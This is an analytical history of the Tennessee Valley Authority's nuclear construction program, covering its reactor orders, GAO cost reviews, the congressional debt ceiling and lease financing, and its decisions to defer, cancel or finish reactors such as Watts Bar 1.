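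Wagner also saw cheap power as a way to develop the region. He told the senators in 1966 that low rates encouraged people to use more electricity, which contributed to "an improved economy and a better life". Homes in TVA's territory used about two and a half times as much electricity as the national average. Income per person had risen from 45 to 70 percent of the national figure since 1933, though many things besides electricity had contributed. When he announced Browns Ferry, Wagner called a nuclear plant the best way for TVA to meet its duty to supply low-cost power, according to TVA's *Nuclear Energy* (2012). On his view, a plant with lower running costs would help develop the region as well as save money.

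National forecasts were also high. According to Bradford (2016), a former NRC commissioner, the Atomic Energy Commission predicted in 1972 that the country would need 1,000 reactors by 2000. Seventeen would have been a modest share of that total for the nation's largest utility. After the oil embargo of 1973, according to Stafford, TVA's directors also expected industries to switch from scarce fuels to electricity. This helps explain why they ordered four more reactors in 1974, as growth was slowing.

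An unnamed reactor salesman quoted in Power Magazine gave a less flattering explanation. He recalled that Wagner would listen to an hour's pitch for a new technology and answer, "I'll take two units." That does not fit the first order, which followed months of work on competing bids. The anecdote is also weak evidence about the later orders, because the same article includes a fifth supplier and gas-cooled reactors in TVA's program, and neither appears in the order-by-order history.

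### Designs that nobody had yet operated

According to Bradford, all of TVA's reactors were at least four times larger than any that had operated for long in the United States. In 1966 General Electric's most recent proposal to the Atomic Energy Commission was for a 752-megawatt unit, but it offered TVA one of 1,098 megawatts, before subtracting the power the plant itself would use. To reach that output, it planned to get 30 percent more power from a core the same size as those in its earlier designs, mainly by spreading the heat more evenly and reducing the design margins.

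TVA's engineers acknowledged that they could not "conclusively" predict how reliable the fuel would be. Similar fuel in other reactors had delivered only about half the energy that General Electric was promising. TVA hired a consulting firm, S. M. Stoller Associates, which started in mid-April 1966 and presented its findings on 13 May. After examining the suppliers' data and measurements from operating reactors, the firm concluded that both suppliers' designs could produce the promised power. The review was short for the largest units yet offered, but its conclusion about output proved correct. By 2012 Browns Ferry had a capacity of 3,300 megawatts, slightly more than its three reactors' original rating.

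TVA did much worse at predicting how long the plant would take to build. Browns Ferry 1 was due in October 1970 and entered commercial service almost four years late. (TVA's 2012 account gives 1973, probably counting from the reactor's first test running.)

Part of the risk came from TVA's decision to design and build the plant itself rather than buy a turnkey plant, which the supplier would have built and handed over complete. TVA's staff recognised that a turnkey plant might give more certainty at a "somewhat higher price", but they expected their own engineers to build one that was cheaper and easier to run. General Electric's firm price covered about $123 million of the $247 million estimate. TVA carried the risk on the rest, including most of the construction work, overheads and interest. For an extra $850,000, General Electric would also pay penalties if its equipment caused long outages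 in the first year, but only up to $7 million for the two reactors.

TVA had considerable experience building dams and coal plants, and it might have been able to manage one reactor project. But it kept adding projects until the same organisation was responsible for seven sites. TVA now limits itself to one nuclear construction project at a time, a rule it attributes to this experience.

TVA was also buying five designs from four suppliers. Each design needed its own safety analysis, spare parts and operator training, and crews could apply less of what they had learned at one site to the next. TVA tried to standardise in 1972 and 1974, when it chose the same General Electric design for six reactors and saved money by ordering their equipment together. But that design was about as new as the Browns Ferry design had been in 1966. The two Bellefonte reactors were the last ordered from Babcock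 & Wilcox, whose design drew special scrutiny after one of its reactors partly melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979.

TVA made all these risks worse by starting other reactors before the first had run. When Browns Ferry 1 entered service, TVA was already building six others, and it started on Bellefonte that year. If a fault showed up in operation, TVA would have to change drawings, and sometimes concrete and pipework, at several sites. Within eight months, a fire at Browns Ferry provided the first major lesson and led the NRC to tighten its fire protection rules.

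### What TVA could have ordered instead

TVA could have moved more slowly from the start. General Electric offered a firm price for the second Browns Ferry reactor even if TVA took it a year later. TVA estimated that the coal plant would have cost an extra $8.1 million a year. That was a small price for postponing a new technology if the reactors ran late, but a high one if they performed as promised.

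By 1970 the board's best alternative was to pause reactor orders. If it had waited for Browns Ferry 1 to complete a year of commercial service before ordering more reactors after Bellefonte, it would not have ordered Hartsville, Phipps Bend or Yellow Creek before August 1975. By then it would have seen demand growth slow sharply.

If demand kept growing as TVA expected, each year of the pause would have left it 1,500 megawatts short, the output of about one and a quarter reactors. It could have covered some of that with another coal plant or with gas turbines, which it was already installing at Memphis. It also exchanged 1,800 megawatts with utilities to the south and southwest, whose demand peaked in summer. Replacing several years of missing reactors this way would have been expensive, but TVA would have needed to do so only if its forecast was right. Bradford estimates that customers paid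 at least $10 billion for the ten reactors that TVA never finished. That total includes Bellefonte, so a pause after 1970 would have saved only part of it.

TVA could also have ordered two reactors at Hartsville instead of four, with an option on the other two. The suppliers were willing to sell options, as the 1970 bids show. An option would have cost money and might have raised the final price, but it would have let the board wait for two more years of demand figures.

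Using a single design would have meant sometimes turning down the cheapest bid. In 1966 Westinghouse's reactors would have cost TVA $2.7 million a year more than General Electric's, which gives an idea of what staying with one supplier could have cost. In return, TVA could have used the same drawings, training and spare parts at every site. But one design fault could have shut down the whole fleet.

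With shared ownership, another utility would have paid for part of a plant and taken part of its output. A half share of Hartsville, for example, was equivalent to two reactors. A private partner would also have made its own demand forecast and answered to its own state commission, giving TVA an outside check. But TVA was barred by law from supplying power outside its territory, which made such a deal difficult, and it might have needed Congress to change the law.

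### Estimates that assumed nothing would go wrong

Auditors examined the estimates for the last eight reactors only after construction had begun. GAO's *Tennessee Valley Authority Can Improve Estimates and Should Reassess Reserve Requirements* (22 March 1979) found that TVA had scheduled Hartsville, Phipps Bend and Yellow Creek without allowing for bad weather, labour shortages, scheduling difficulties, late supplies, or changes in regulations and design. The schedules would hold only under the best conditions, and GAO thought TVA probably could not meet them.

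Nearly all these omissions made the estimate too low. Bad weather or a late delivery can delay a reactor by months, while good weather rarely saves as much time. Delays add to the cost because TVA keeps paying staff and interest while the plant earns nothing. GAO concluded that TVA had underestimated the cost of each plant by at least several hundred million dollars, so the total error for all three was probably around a billion dollars or more.

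Yet GAO did not conclude that TVA should stop. It found that the errors were too small to remove nuclear power's calculated cost advantage, and that TVA would need more capacity in the 1980s than its existing plants and those under construction could supply. Later events undermined both conclusions. The accident at Three Mile Island happened six days after GAO published its findings, and the regulatory changes that TVA had left out of its schedules became much larger. By December 1980 GAO was warning of a possible surplus of capacity.

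### What outsiders had to approve

In 1966 TVA's staff treated the construction permit they needed from the Atomic Energy Commission purely as a question of safety. They examined whether the site and design would satisfy the commission, and expected an answer in six to twelve months. The permit for Sequoyah took 22 months. Until 1975 the commission had a legal duty to promote nuclear power as well as license reactors, and it forecast that 1,000 reactors would be built.

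Licensing reviews began to cover the need for power only after TVA's first five orders. The National Environmental Policy Act took effect in January 1970, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs reactors in Maryland, that the commission had to weigh a plant's environmental costs against its benefits. Since an unneeded plant has little benefit, reviewers had to consider demand. But they generally asked whether the utility's forecast was reasonable, which is an easier test to pass than whether the plant was the best use of the money. They also asked this after the utility had ordered the reactor, and TVA got permits for all 17.

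When TVA asked Congress to raise the ceiling on its bonds, members twice heard reasons to attach conditions or slow down. In 1966 Dunn asked the Senate committee to cancel the extra borrowing authority if TVA built any more reactors before the country had found enough cheap uranium. He accepted that it was too late to stop Browns Ferry, and said openly that he spoke for the coal industry. Congress raised the ceiling without his condition.

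The second warning came from the President's budget office, which had no fuel to sell. In June 1970 TVA's supporters in the House wanted to raise its borrowing ceiling from $1.75 billion to $5 billion. James Schlesinger, the office's acting director, recommended $3.5 billion because growth in demand was hard to project and the Atomic Energy Commission's future purchases were uncertain. Wagner said TVA supported the lower figure. Schlesinger expected that limit to bring TVA back for another review in fiscal year 1973, and TVA ordered the four Hartsville reactors in the middle of that year. But Congress chose $5 billion, and TVA placed its last eight orders before it had to request a higher ceiling.

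## Borrowing under a limit set by Congress

In 1970 Schlesinger wanted a bond ceiling low enough to bring TVA back to Congress within about three years. Normally, TVA kept building if Congress did nothing. But TVA could not legally sell bonds beyond the ceiling, so once it reached that limit, congressional inaction would eventually have stopped much of the construction. To continue, TVA had to win a majority in both houses, and members could demand something in return.

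The ceiling applies to what TVA owes at any one time. When TVA repays a bond, it can sell another without asking Congress, so the ceiling restrains TVA only when its debt is close to the limit. TVA's *Debt and Other Obligations* lists the two kinds of bonds it had outstanding in September 2025: power bonds, which run for one to 50 years, and discount notes, which fall due in less than a year.

### Four increases

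The table sets the ceilings beside the state of the nuclear program at the end of each year.

| Year | Ceiling | Reactors ordered | Construction begun | In service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | $750 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1966 | $1.75 billion | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1970 | $5 billion | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| 1975 | $15 billion | 17 | 9 | 2 |
| 1979 | $30 billion | 17 | 17 | 3 |

The 1975 vote was probably Congress's best opportunity to shrink the program. TVA had ordered all 17 reactors but had not started building eight of them, which it later cancelled after spending almost $5 billion on them. Growth in demand had already slowed, and a fire had damaged Browns Ferry that year. Congress could have approved enough borrowing for the nine reactors under way and asked TVA to come back before starting the rest. Instead, it raised the ceiling from $5 billion to $15 billion.

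By 1979 there was more evidence against the program. GAO had criticised TVA's forecasts and warned that TVA had underestimated the cost of its last three plants. The accident at Three Mile Island had made new safety rules likely, and in May TVA's own board delayed four reactors. Congress still doubled the ceiling that year. A refusal would have done more damage than in 1975, because all the reactors were now in service or under construction, and TVA might have had to abandon half-built plants.

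Congress had reasonable grounds for setting a generous limit. A utility in the middle of ten-year projects needs to know that it can pay to finish them, and inflation was raising the cost of everything TVA bought. That justified enough borrowing for several years of work, after which Congress could vote again. Instead, Congress raised the limit so high that TVA has not needed another increase since.

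### What a lower ceiling would have done

At the end of fiscal 1983, TVA's debt under the limit was about $15 billion, roughly the ceiling Congress had set in 1975. TVA had therefore used almost none of the extra $15 billion Congress added in 1979. Its reactor cancellations in 1982 and 1984 reduced what it needed to borrow. Congress had chosen the $30 billion limit when TVA was building all 17 reactors, and did not lower it afterwards.

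By September 1994 the debt under the limit had reached $25.5 billion, according to GAO, of which $22.2 billion was long-term and $3.3 billion short-term. It had grown by $10.5 billion in eleven years, an average of about $950 million a year. TVA's total debt of about $26 billion also included some $400 million of old appropriations that it still had to repay to the Treasury and that did not count towards the limit.

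If Congress had raised the ceiling to $20 billion in 1979 instead of $30 billion, TVA, borrowing at that average rate, would have reached it around the start of 1989, a little over five years after September 1983. It would have reached a ceiling of $25 billion in early 1994.

This example assumes that TVA's debt grew by the same amount each year, which it probably did not. It also assumes that TVA would have borrowed just as much under a lower limit. TVA might instead have raised its rates, slowed construction or found financing that did not count toward the limit. To avoid a sudden halt, it would also have had to ask Congress to raise the limit before reaching it.

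A vote in 1989 would have come too late for the eight cancelled reactors but before large cost increases at other plants. Between fiscal 1990 and 1994, the estimated cost of bringing Watts Bar 1 into operation rose by about $1.6 billion, and that of returning Browns Ferry 3 to service rose by about $1.2 billion. Congress might well have approved the money anyway, since it had granted all four earlier increases in the borrowing limit and in 1970 had given TVA more than TVA's chairman supported. But members would have had to vote after all five licensed reactors had shut down, and TVA would have had to explain its remaining projects to get their votes.

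Even without a deadline, Congress could still ask questions. GAO's *TVA Nuclear Power* (1986) answered a congressional request for information about the reactor shutdown, future rate increases and TVA's plans to repay its federal loans. TVA could keep borrowing even if the response to the report was unfavourable.

Congress paid more attention as TVA's debt approached the $30 billion limit. The debt's growth was one of the concerns at a House subcommittee hearing in March 1994, after which several members asked GAO for the review it published in 1995. In December 1994 TVA announced that by the end of fiscal 1997 it would hold its debt $2 billion to $3 billion below the limit. GAO thought TVA had avoided a cash-flow problem only because it could still borrow nearly $4 billion.

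By 2008, when TVA owed about $25.2 billion, the ceiling was also affecting plans for new reactors. Electricity Forum's *TVA may face debt cap* reports that two former chairmen, Freeman and Craven Crowell, worried that new reactors at Bellefonte, along with pollution controls for coal plants, would force TVA to ask Congress to raise the limit. The chairman at the time, Bill Sansom, said the issue was not immediate but would need attention.

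Inflation caused much of the tightening. GAO calculated in 2017 that the $30 billion limit set in 1979 was equivalent to about $83 billion in 2016 dollars, so the limit had lost almost two-thirds of its real value. It was loosest in the 1980s, when TVA was spending heavily on reactors, and became stricter later without any decision by Congress.

### Why lenders did not examine the reactors

Lenders can restrain a company by charging it more interest or refusing to lend. They had little reason to do either to TVA.

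TVA repaid its bonds from the revenue of the whole power system, so bondholders did not depend on any one plant. If a reactor failed, TVA could recover its cost from captive customers through the price of power from its dams and coal plants.

Lenders also relied on what they saw as an implicit guarantee that the government would step in before TVA defaulted. GAO concluded in 1995 that TVA's federal links and high debt limit had together enabled it to borrow the billions it spent on reactors. GAO also thought the government was at risk for part of the debt if TVA could not compete with other utilities.

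These two protections help explain how TVA's bonds could earn the highest rating, AAA, while its construction program was in trouble. A credit rating measures how likely bondholders are to be repaid, not whether the borrower is spending the money well. If customers or taxpayers will cover the loss, a bond can be very safe even when it finances a reactor that nobody needs.

The protections also weakened lenders' incentive to investigate. A lender to a company whose only asset was a reactor could avoid a large loss by paying engineers to find out whether the reactor would be five years late. A TVA bondholder would have little reason to pay for the same study, because the delay would hardly change the chance of repayment.

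Once TVA began selling all its bonds to the Federal Financing Bank in 1974, it no longer had to convince private investors. Because the bank was a federal body, the government would have borne the first loss if TVA had defaulted on those bonds, whether or not it had guaranteed them. The Treasury was therefore exposed to the reactor program, but the bank did not question the program. The debt ceiling set by Congress was now the main outside limit on TVA's borrowing, and in 1979 Congress raised it far above what TVA owed.

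### Borrowing that does not count

A debt limit also depends on what the law counts as debt. If TVA sells something it needs and rents it back, it gets cash now and owes payments later, much as it would with a loan.

GAO's *TVA's Nuclear Fuel Sale and Leaseback Arrangement Needs Further Analysis* (1982) concerns an early case in which the Seven States Energy Corporation bought nuclear fuel from TVA and leased it back. The Federal Financing Bank provided the financing and had committed up to $2 billion, about 7 percent of TVA's bond ceiling. Formally, however, Seven States was the borrower and TVA was only renting fuel.

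GAO expected TVA to need more than $2 billion by the late 1980s. It wanted the congressional oversight committees to set up a process for approving such deals, because they could add to total federal borrowing. It also asked TVA to study the costs and benefits over 30 years, using low, medium and high demand forecasts and including the full effect of deferring interest. TVA refused, saying it could end the arrangement with 120 days' notice. This was a poor reason, since the right to leave did not show whether the deal was cheaper than a bond, and TVA would still have needed fuel. GAO eventually closed both recommendations as not implemented, noting that TVA's use of the bank was highly controversial and that action would be hard to get.

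The fuel deal showed that TVA could raise a large sum through a lease without a vote in Congress. TVA probably did not make the deal mainly to get around the borrowing ceiling, because it still had about half its bond allowance unused.

TVA used a more complicated arrangement, called a lease-leaseback, in fiscal 2000, 2002 and 2003. It leased 24 generators, built to meet peak demand, to private investors for 50 years and immediately leased them back for 20. The investors paid TVA cash upfront and could claim tax benefits, while TVA kept legal title and made lease payments. After 20 years TVA could buy out the investors' remaining interest at the market price. By May 2003 TVA had raised about $945 million this way.

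In 2003 GAO found that these leases had substantially the same economic effect as ordinary debt. The President's budget office recorded them as debt in the federal budget, but TVA listed them as "other liabilities" in its accounts and did not count them towards the ceiling. GAO accepted that TVA's position was not unreasonable, because the law was unclear, and suggested that Congress might clarify the law. TVA's chairman expressed concern about this, and Congress did not change the law.

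The leases also made TVA's progress in paying off debt look better than it was. TVA reduced its reported debt from $27.4 billion to $25.3 billion in the five years to September 2002. The leases equalled 45 percent of that $2.1 billion reduction, although TVA signed some of them shortly after the period ended. At the time, TVA was also considering other financing outside the ceiling to help pay for restarting Browns Ferry 1, a project it expected to cost about $1.8 billion.

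By September 2016 TVA owed about $24 billion that it counted towards the limit and another $2 billion that it did not. The $2 billion included leases and advance payments from customers in return for cheaper power later. The limit still covered most of TVA's borrowing, but TVA had been able to choose financing that the limit did not cover, and nobody outside TVA had made it treat that financing as debt.

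### The debate in 2026

TVA raised another $2 billion in fiscal 2026 through a lease financing for its new gas plant at Cumberland. In TVA's *Third Quarter Fiscal Year 2026 Earnings Webcast* (2026), its chief financial officer, Tom Rice, said that 127 investors had initially ordered $6.7 billion of the debt, more than three times the amount offered. TVA's total financing obligations were $24.9 billion at the end of June.

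The ceiling is still $30 billion. TVA executives were discussing an increase with members of Congress in October 2026 (Dassow, 2026, *TVA meeting with members of Congress about raising $30B debt ceiling*). Rice argued that a higher limit would let TVA finance power plants with bonds, which carry lower interest than the third-party finance it would otherwise use. If he is right, the present ceiling can make a plant more expensive without preventing TVA from building it. Counting leases as debt would bring them under the ceiling but also leave TVA with less room to borrow.

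In *TVA Is Cash Rich, Still Wants Congress to Raise Its Debt Limit*, Maggie Shober of the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group, objected in November that TVA was trying to rush a "massive increase" in the limit through the outgoing Congress. TVA had ended its fiscal year in September with $24 billion of debt, $1 billion less than it had projected. That left at least $6 billion of room under the limit, and probably more, because some of TVA's debt does not count toward it. Dassow (2026), in *Trump budget does not propose privatizing TVA as utility's debt rises*, reports that the uncounted part is about $1.7 billion, based on federal budget figures.

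TVA may still need a higher limit within a few years. TVA (2026) lists more than $13 billion of planned investment through fiscal 2029 and expects the region to need 11 to 32 gigawatts of new capacity by 2040. TVA's operations brought in $1.9 billion of cash in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, an annual rate of about $2.5 billion. If TVA spent all of that cash on the planned investment for three years, it would still need about $5.4 billion. It could borrow that much under the present limit, but it would have little room left to borrow for anything else, such as a large reactor program. Congress has time to examine the plans before it votes on a higher limit.

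Another advocacy group, Appalachian Voices, accepts in *More guardrails for TVA before it gets to spend more money!* (2026) that $30 billion is less than TVA now needs, but urges Congress to pass the TVA Transparency Act before raising the limit. The TVA board's committees draft resolutions and recommend how the full board should vote. The bill would open their meetings to the public and require better notices, agendas and minutes. This is a modest condition, because the bill would not let anyone outside TVA reject a plant. The bill's supporters have more leverage while TVA needs a vote from Congress, which it last needed over its debt limit in 1979.

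## Deciding to defer, cancel or finish reactors

TVA was allowed to borrow up to $30 billion, so it did not have to stop building when demand slowed. Its board decided whether to continue, defer or cancel a reactor. When a reactor is deferred, work stops but the project is not abandoned, so the money already spent stays on the books as an asset. TVA deferred four reactors in 1979, delayed them again in 1980, and cancelled them and four others in 1982 and 1984. During the 1980s it also suspended work on Watts Bar 2 and both Bellefonte reactors, and by 1995 it had still not decided what to do with them.

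### Two deferrals in a year

Freeman told the Senate Appropriations Committee in December 1980 that the board had dropped plans for two further reactors after receiving bids. This was its cheapest cutback because it had not yet ordered anything. The four reactors it deferred in May 1979 were already under construction. The table shows how the completion dates changed for those four and for three reactors that TVA did not defer.

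| Reactor | Due before May 1979 | Due after the first deferral | Due after the second deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartsville B1 | June 1985 | June 1989 | April 1995 |
| Hartsville B2 | June 1986 | June 1990 | April 1996 |
| Phipps Bend 2 | September 1986 | August 1989 | April 1994 |
| Yellow Creek 2 | November 1986 | April 1988 | April 1993 |
| Hartsville A1 (not deferred) | December 1984 | July 1986 | July 1988 |
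| Bellefonte 1 (not deferred) | March 1983 | September 1983 | December 1985 |
| Watts Bar 1 (not deferred) | December 1980 | September 1981 | November 1982 |

TVA attributed the slippage at the last three to unplanned delays. These delays set Hartsville A1 back more than three and a half years without a board decision to slow it down.

The deferred reactors were at an early stage. Freeman said TVA could bring them into operation about eight years after deciding to proceed. TVA had started Hartsville B1 in 1977 and expected to finish it in 1985, so the remaining work would take about as long as TVA had originally allowed for the whole job.

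Deferring the four reactors did not stop the spending. TVA told the senators that it could not separate the equipment orders for paired reactors, so deliveries would continue and it would have to build large warehouses for the equipment. It also owed interest on everything it had borrowed. Peach reported that the last six reactors on the schedule, including the four deferred ones, had required $24.6 million of revenue in fiscal 1978 and $116.5 million in 1980.

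### Who wanted to stop

James Sasser, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, was the most persistent critic in Congress. He had worried about overbuilding since GAO's 1978 review, and he held a hearing in Knoxville in February 1979, three months before the first deferral. Peach attributed the deferrals to TVA's falling forecasts, so it is hard to tell how much the hearing influenced them. By December 1980 Sasser feared that the program might have reached "the point of no return", where cancelling more reactors would no longer save money. He acknowledged that Congress had no jurisdiction over the day-to-day running of TVA's power budget.

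TVA's largest industrial customers had good reason to press for cancellation, because the 31 companies in the Tennessee Valley Industrial Committee bought about a fifth of TVA's power, for about $730 million a year. But their chairman, Ron Fogel of the chemical company Monsanto, told Sasser that they could not say whether even the deferrals were right, because TVA had not given them the cost-benefit figures behind the decision. Instead, they asked for changes in how TVA charged for interest.

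Freeman had presided over the deferrals, but he opposed cancelling reactors and said the board was united. He argued that cancellation was irreversible, while a deferred reactor gave TVA a way to meet demand in the 1990s. If TVA cancelled six reactors, it would lose more than $2 billion already invested and another $1 billion in outstanding contracts. Rates would fall by less than 2 percent over the next four or five years, and probably by less than 5 percent after that.

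Freeman's point about irreversibility was sound, but the $2 billion should not have counted, because it was a sunk cost that no later decision could recover. He recognised this elsewhere in the same statement, where he said TVA would go on paying interest on past investments even if it cancelled. The contracts were more complicated. Whatever TVA owed its suppliers under either decision was also sunk, but it reduced the extra amount TVA would have to spend to finish.

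Charles Dean also testified that day, as general manager of Knoxville's city utility, one of TVA's distributors. He replaced Freeman as TVA chairman in 1981, and TVA cancelled all eight reactors while he was chairman.

### The options of December 1980

Peach used TVA's unaudited figures to compare three ways of handling the six reactors at Phipps Bend, Yellow Creek and Hartsville B. The borrowing totals below are sums of TVA's yearly projections.

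| Option | Borrowing for the six reactors, 1981–87 | Added yearly revenue needed by 1987 | Revenue needed per kilowatt-hour in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep four deferred and resume them in 1984 | $4.2 billion | $586 million | 7.40 cents |
| Defer all six, then in 1984 cancel four and resume Yellow Creek | $2.5 billion | $359 million | 7.11 cents |
| Cancel four at once, defer Yellow Creek and resume it in 1984 | $2.0 billion | $287 million | 7.07 cents |

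The extra revenue TVA would need grows each year because each year's borrowing adds interest that it must keep paying. Under the first option, TVA would need an extra $86.5 million in 1981, a further $78.2 million in 1982, and so on until the additions reached $586 million a year. That was in effect the cost of building all six reactors slowly, since work would continue on two and restart on the other four in 1984.

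The second and third options both involved cancelling the two Phipps Bend reactors and the two at Hartsville B. They differed mainly in timing, so the gap between them, about $72 million a year by 1987, is roughly the cost of waiting until 1984 to decide. But in 1981 and 1982 TVA would have to borrow more if it cancelled at once ($754 million) than if it deferred ($593 million), presumably because cancelling meant settling with suppliers. A board worried about the next rate increase would therefore prefer to defer.

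A fourth option was to finish every reactor and transfer the surplus power for ten years or more to utilities that burned oil. TVA had approached utilities in seven states, from Oklahoma to New York. Freeman thought such exchanges could save TVA from $500 million to more than $1 billion a year by 1990, but he declined to tell Sasser how many utilities were interested or whether any was close to signing. Peach warned that TVA's customers would pay the financing costs until the plants were running. They would subsidise other utilities' customers unless the price covered all of TVA's costs and a return on the investment.

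### Why the long-run difference looked small

Cancelling four of the six reactors immediately would have made 1990 rates only about 4.5 percent lower than finishing them all. One reason is that TVA planned to borrow heavily either way. Its projected borrowing for 1981 to 1990 totals $21.1 billion if it kept all six and $17.9 billion if it cancelled four, still a saving of $3.2 billion. More than half of the larger sum was for improving existing plants, power lines and other items. By 1985 the biggest of these was "contingencies", at $724 million for the year.

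The projections also assumed that demand would follow the medium forecast and that TVA would start another round of construction in the early 1990s, partly to replace coal plants as they reached 50 years of age. If TVA cancelled the four reactors, it would have to build more in that round, at higher prices. Cancelling therefore looked more expensive from about 1997, and by 2003 TVA would need about 14 percent more revenue per kilowatt-hour than if it kept the reactors.

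These figures were not adjusted for inflation, so distant costs look large. TVA's planning guidance from October 1980 discounted future costs in the power program by 12 percent a year. At that rate, a dollar in 2003 was worth about 8 cents in 1981. When the whole series up to 2010 is discounted this way, the early savings from cancelling roughly equal the later extra costs.

By TVA's own estimates, cancelling four reactors would roughly break even if demand followed the medium forecast, and would be the better choice if demand was lower. Demand turned out to be much lower. The low forecast was that the region would need 141.5 billion kilowatt-hours in 1990, and Freeman put the chance of demand falling below that forecast at about 7 percent. According to GAO, TVA sold only 122.6 billion kilowatt-hours in fiscal 1994.

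Peach nevertheless recommended deferring four or perhaps six reactors rather than cancelling any immediately, and spending only what was needed to keep a restart possible. TVA could use the next four years to learn more about economic growth and how customers responded to prices, and cheaper ways of generating power might appear in the meantime. The advice was reasonable given the uncertainty, and the four years served as an approximate deadline.

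### Eight cancellations

In 1982 TVA cancelled Phipps Bend and Hartsville B, the four reactors that two of the options had marked for cancellation. In 1984 it cancelled Hartsville A and Yellow Creek, four more reactors that none of the options had proposed cancelling. All the options assumed that TVA would finish Hartsville A, and under the two that included cancellations, construction at Yellow Creek would restart in 1984.

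TVA had spent almost $5 billion on the eight reactors, or about $600 million each. That was more than twice what Freeman had reported for six of them in December 1980, though some of the difference was earlier spending at Hartsville A. The deferrals limited the loss at the reactors they covered. But TVA kept building at all three sites after its forecasts had begun to fall, so it would have lost less if it had decided sooner.

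Freeman had told the senators that nobody seriously proposed cancelling Sequoyah, Watts Bar or Bellefonte, because they were too close to completion. At the time, TVA expected to finish Watts Bar 2 in August 1983 and the second Bellefonte reactor in September 1986. It finished Watts Bar 2 in 2016 and never finished Bellefonte. His reasoning was correct for a plant that is nearly finished, but it depended on an estimate of the remaining work.

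### Counting only the cost to complete

Suppose a utility has spent $4 billion on a reactor and needs another $500 million to finish it. If the same power from another source would cost $1 billion, the utility should finish the reactor, even though the total of $4.5 billion is far more than the alternative. The $4 billion is already spent in either case, so the utility should compare only the cost of finishing and running the plant with the cost of the alternative.

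The rule works if the estimate is right, but an owner that keeps underestimating the remaining cost can follow it and approve a series of small payments, each expected to be the last. GAO recorded TVA's estimates for Watts Bar 1 at the end of five successive fiscal years.

| | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spent so far (millions) | $4,773 | $5,151 | $5,553 | $6,035 | $6,445 |
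| Estimated cost to complete (millions) | $476 | $805 | $479 | $516 | $355 |
| Expected start of commercial operation | March 1992 | March 1994 | June 1994 | January 1995 | February 1996 |

In September 1990 the reactor was estimated to need another 18 months and $476 million to begin operating. TVA spent $1.67 billion on it over the next four years, after which it was still 17 months from operation (TVA set the last date in the table in June 1995) and needed another $355 million. The cost to complete it from 1990 was therefore about $2.0 billion, more than four times the estimate.

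If another source of power would have cost $1 billion, TVA would have decided to finish the reactor in every one of those years, because each estimate was below that figure. It would have ended up paying twice the price of the alternative, even though each decision would have looked reasonable and nobody would have mistakenly counted sunk costs.

Money already spent should not count as a cost when deciding whether to finish a reactor, but it is good evidence about the next estimate. A reviewer could have compared each year's forecast with what TVA then spent and raised the new estimate accordingly. The reviewer could also have checked the estimate against the physical work left to do. TVA and the NRC had agreed on 28 correction programs that TVA had to complete before it could get a license. One involved replacing 457 miles of electrical cable. By March 1995 TVA had closed out 10 of the programs,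 which was a reason to doubt that only a few hundred million dollars' worth of work remained.

Browns Ferry 3, which TVA was repairing after the 1985 shutdown, had a similar problem to Watts Bar 1. Its estimated cost to complete was $510 million in 1990 and $524 million in 1994, even though TVA spent nearly $1.2 billion there in between.

### Watts Bar 1 at 2.1, 2.8 or 5.6 cents

In February 1994 TVA estimated that power from Watts Bar 1 would cost 2.1 cents per kilowatt-hour in its first year, excluding the money already spent. Alternatives such as payments to customers for using less electricity cost around 3.5 cents, so finishing the reactor looked much cheaper. GAO repeated the calculation, changing two inputs and keeping TVA's assumptions for everything else, including interest, fuel, maintenance and the plant's eventual dismantling.

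| | TVA | GAO's first scenario | GAO's second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to complete from September 1993 (millions) | $515 | $765 | $1,165 |
| Capacity factor | 76 percent | 66 percent | 38 percent |
| First-year cost per kilowatt-hour | 2.1 cents | 2.8 cents | 5.6 cents |

The first scenario did not depend on pessimistic assumptions. Its $765 million was the $410 million TVA had spent in fiscal 1994 plus the $355 million it still expected to spend. The 66 percent was the average capacity factor of TVA's three operating reactors since they restarted.

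For the second scenario, GAO added a year's delay at $1.1 million a day, or about $400 million. It also used a capacity factor of 38 percent, the average for all five licensed reactors since they first started up. That is half of TVA's 76 percent, so the interest and staff costs per kilowatt-hour would about double.

Watts Bar 1 was still cheaper than the alternatives at 2.8 cents, so correcting TVA's most obvious errors did not change the decision. It was much more expensive than them at 5.6 cents. The choice depended on whether the new reactor would run as well as TVA's restarted units or only as well as the whole fleet had over its lifetime, including the years when all five reactors were shut down. The second scenario was harsh because it assumed that TVA had learned nothing from the shutdown, but it was based on TVA's record, and TVA had no comparable evidence for 76 percent. Watts Bar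 1 started operating in 1996, so the extra year's delay did not happen.

In the mid-1990s, TVA was preparing a long-term plan that compared ways of meeting demand, but it left out the question of whether to finish Watts Bar 1 and Browns Ferry 3. It argued that stopping work on them until the plan was ready would cost too much. The two projects were costing nearly $2 million a day, and they were the only reactors on which the plan could still have saved large sums.

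### Why deferring was easier than cancelling

When TVA cancelled a reactor, it had to start charging customers for the money it had spent. It spread those charges over ten years for the eight reactors it cancelled. While a reactor was deferred, customers paid only the interest. By 1994 TVA carried Watts Bar 2 and the two Bellefonte reactors on its books at $6.2 billion. Cancelling them and recovering that amount over ten years would have required another $620 million a year, or about 12 percent more revenue.

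GAO found that TVA had "great latitude" over when to recognise that cost and over how many years. TVA's board decided whether to defer or cancel a reactor, and it also set the rates that would have to rise after a cancellation. Auditors could criticise the delay, but nobody outside TVA could set a deadline for a decision.

Despite this freedom, TVA cancelled the first eight reactors and accepted a charge of almost $500 million a year for them. It made those decisions within about four years of the hearing, as Peach had suggested. TVA faced no such timetable for the other three. They were also further along, so it was easier to believe that TVA would finish them someday.

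### Signs of an undeclared cancellation

A deferral is worth paying for only if the owner might really resume work. One warning sign that it won't is a completion date that slips by more than a year each year. Between May 1979 and May 1980, the date for Hartsville B1 moved back by almost six years. Another is that the reactor would be justified only by an unlikely level of demand, such as TVA's high-demand case in 1980.

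The owner's plans can also show whether it still intends to finish a reactor. If the budget pays for storage and preservation but not for construction, nobody expects work to resume soon. By 1995 TVA was considering whether to convert its unfinished reactors to natural gas, replace them with other sources of power, find partners to help finish them, or keep them as they were "pending a later decision". It was also considering cancelling them and spreading the cost over 30 years. An owner weighing those choices no longer has a plan to finish, although it still records the reactors as construction in progress.

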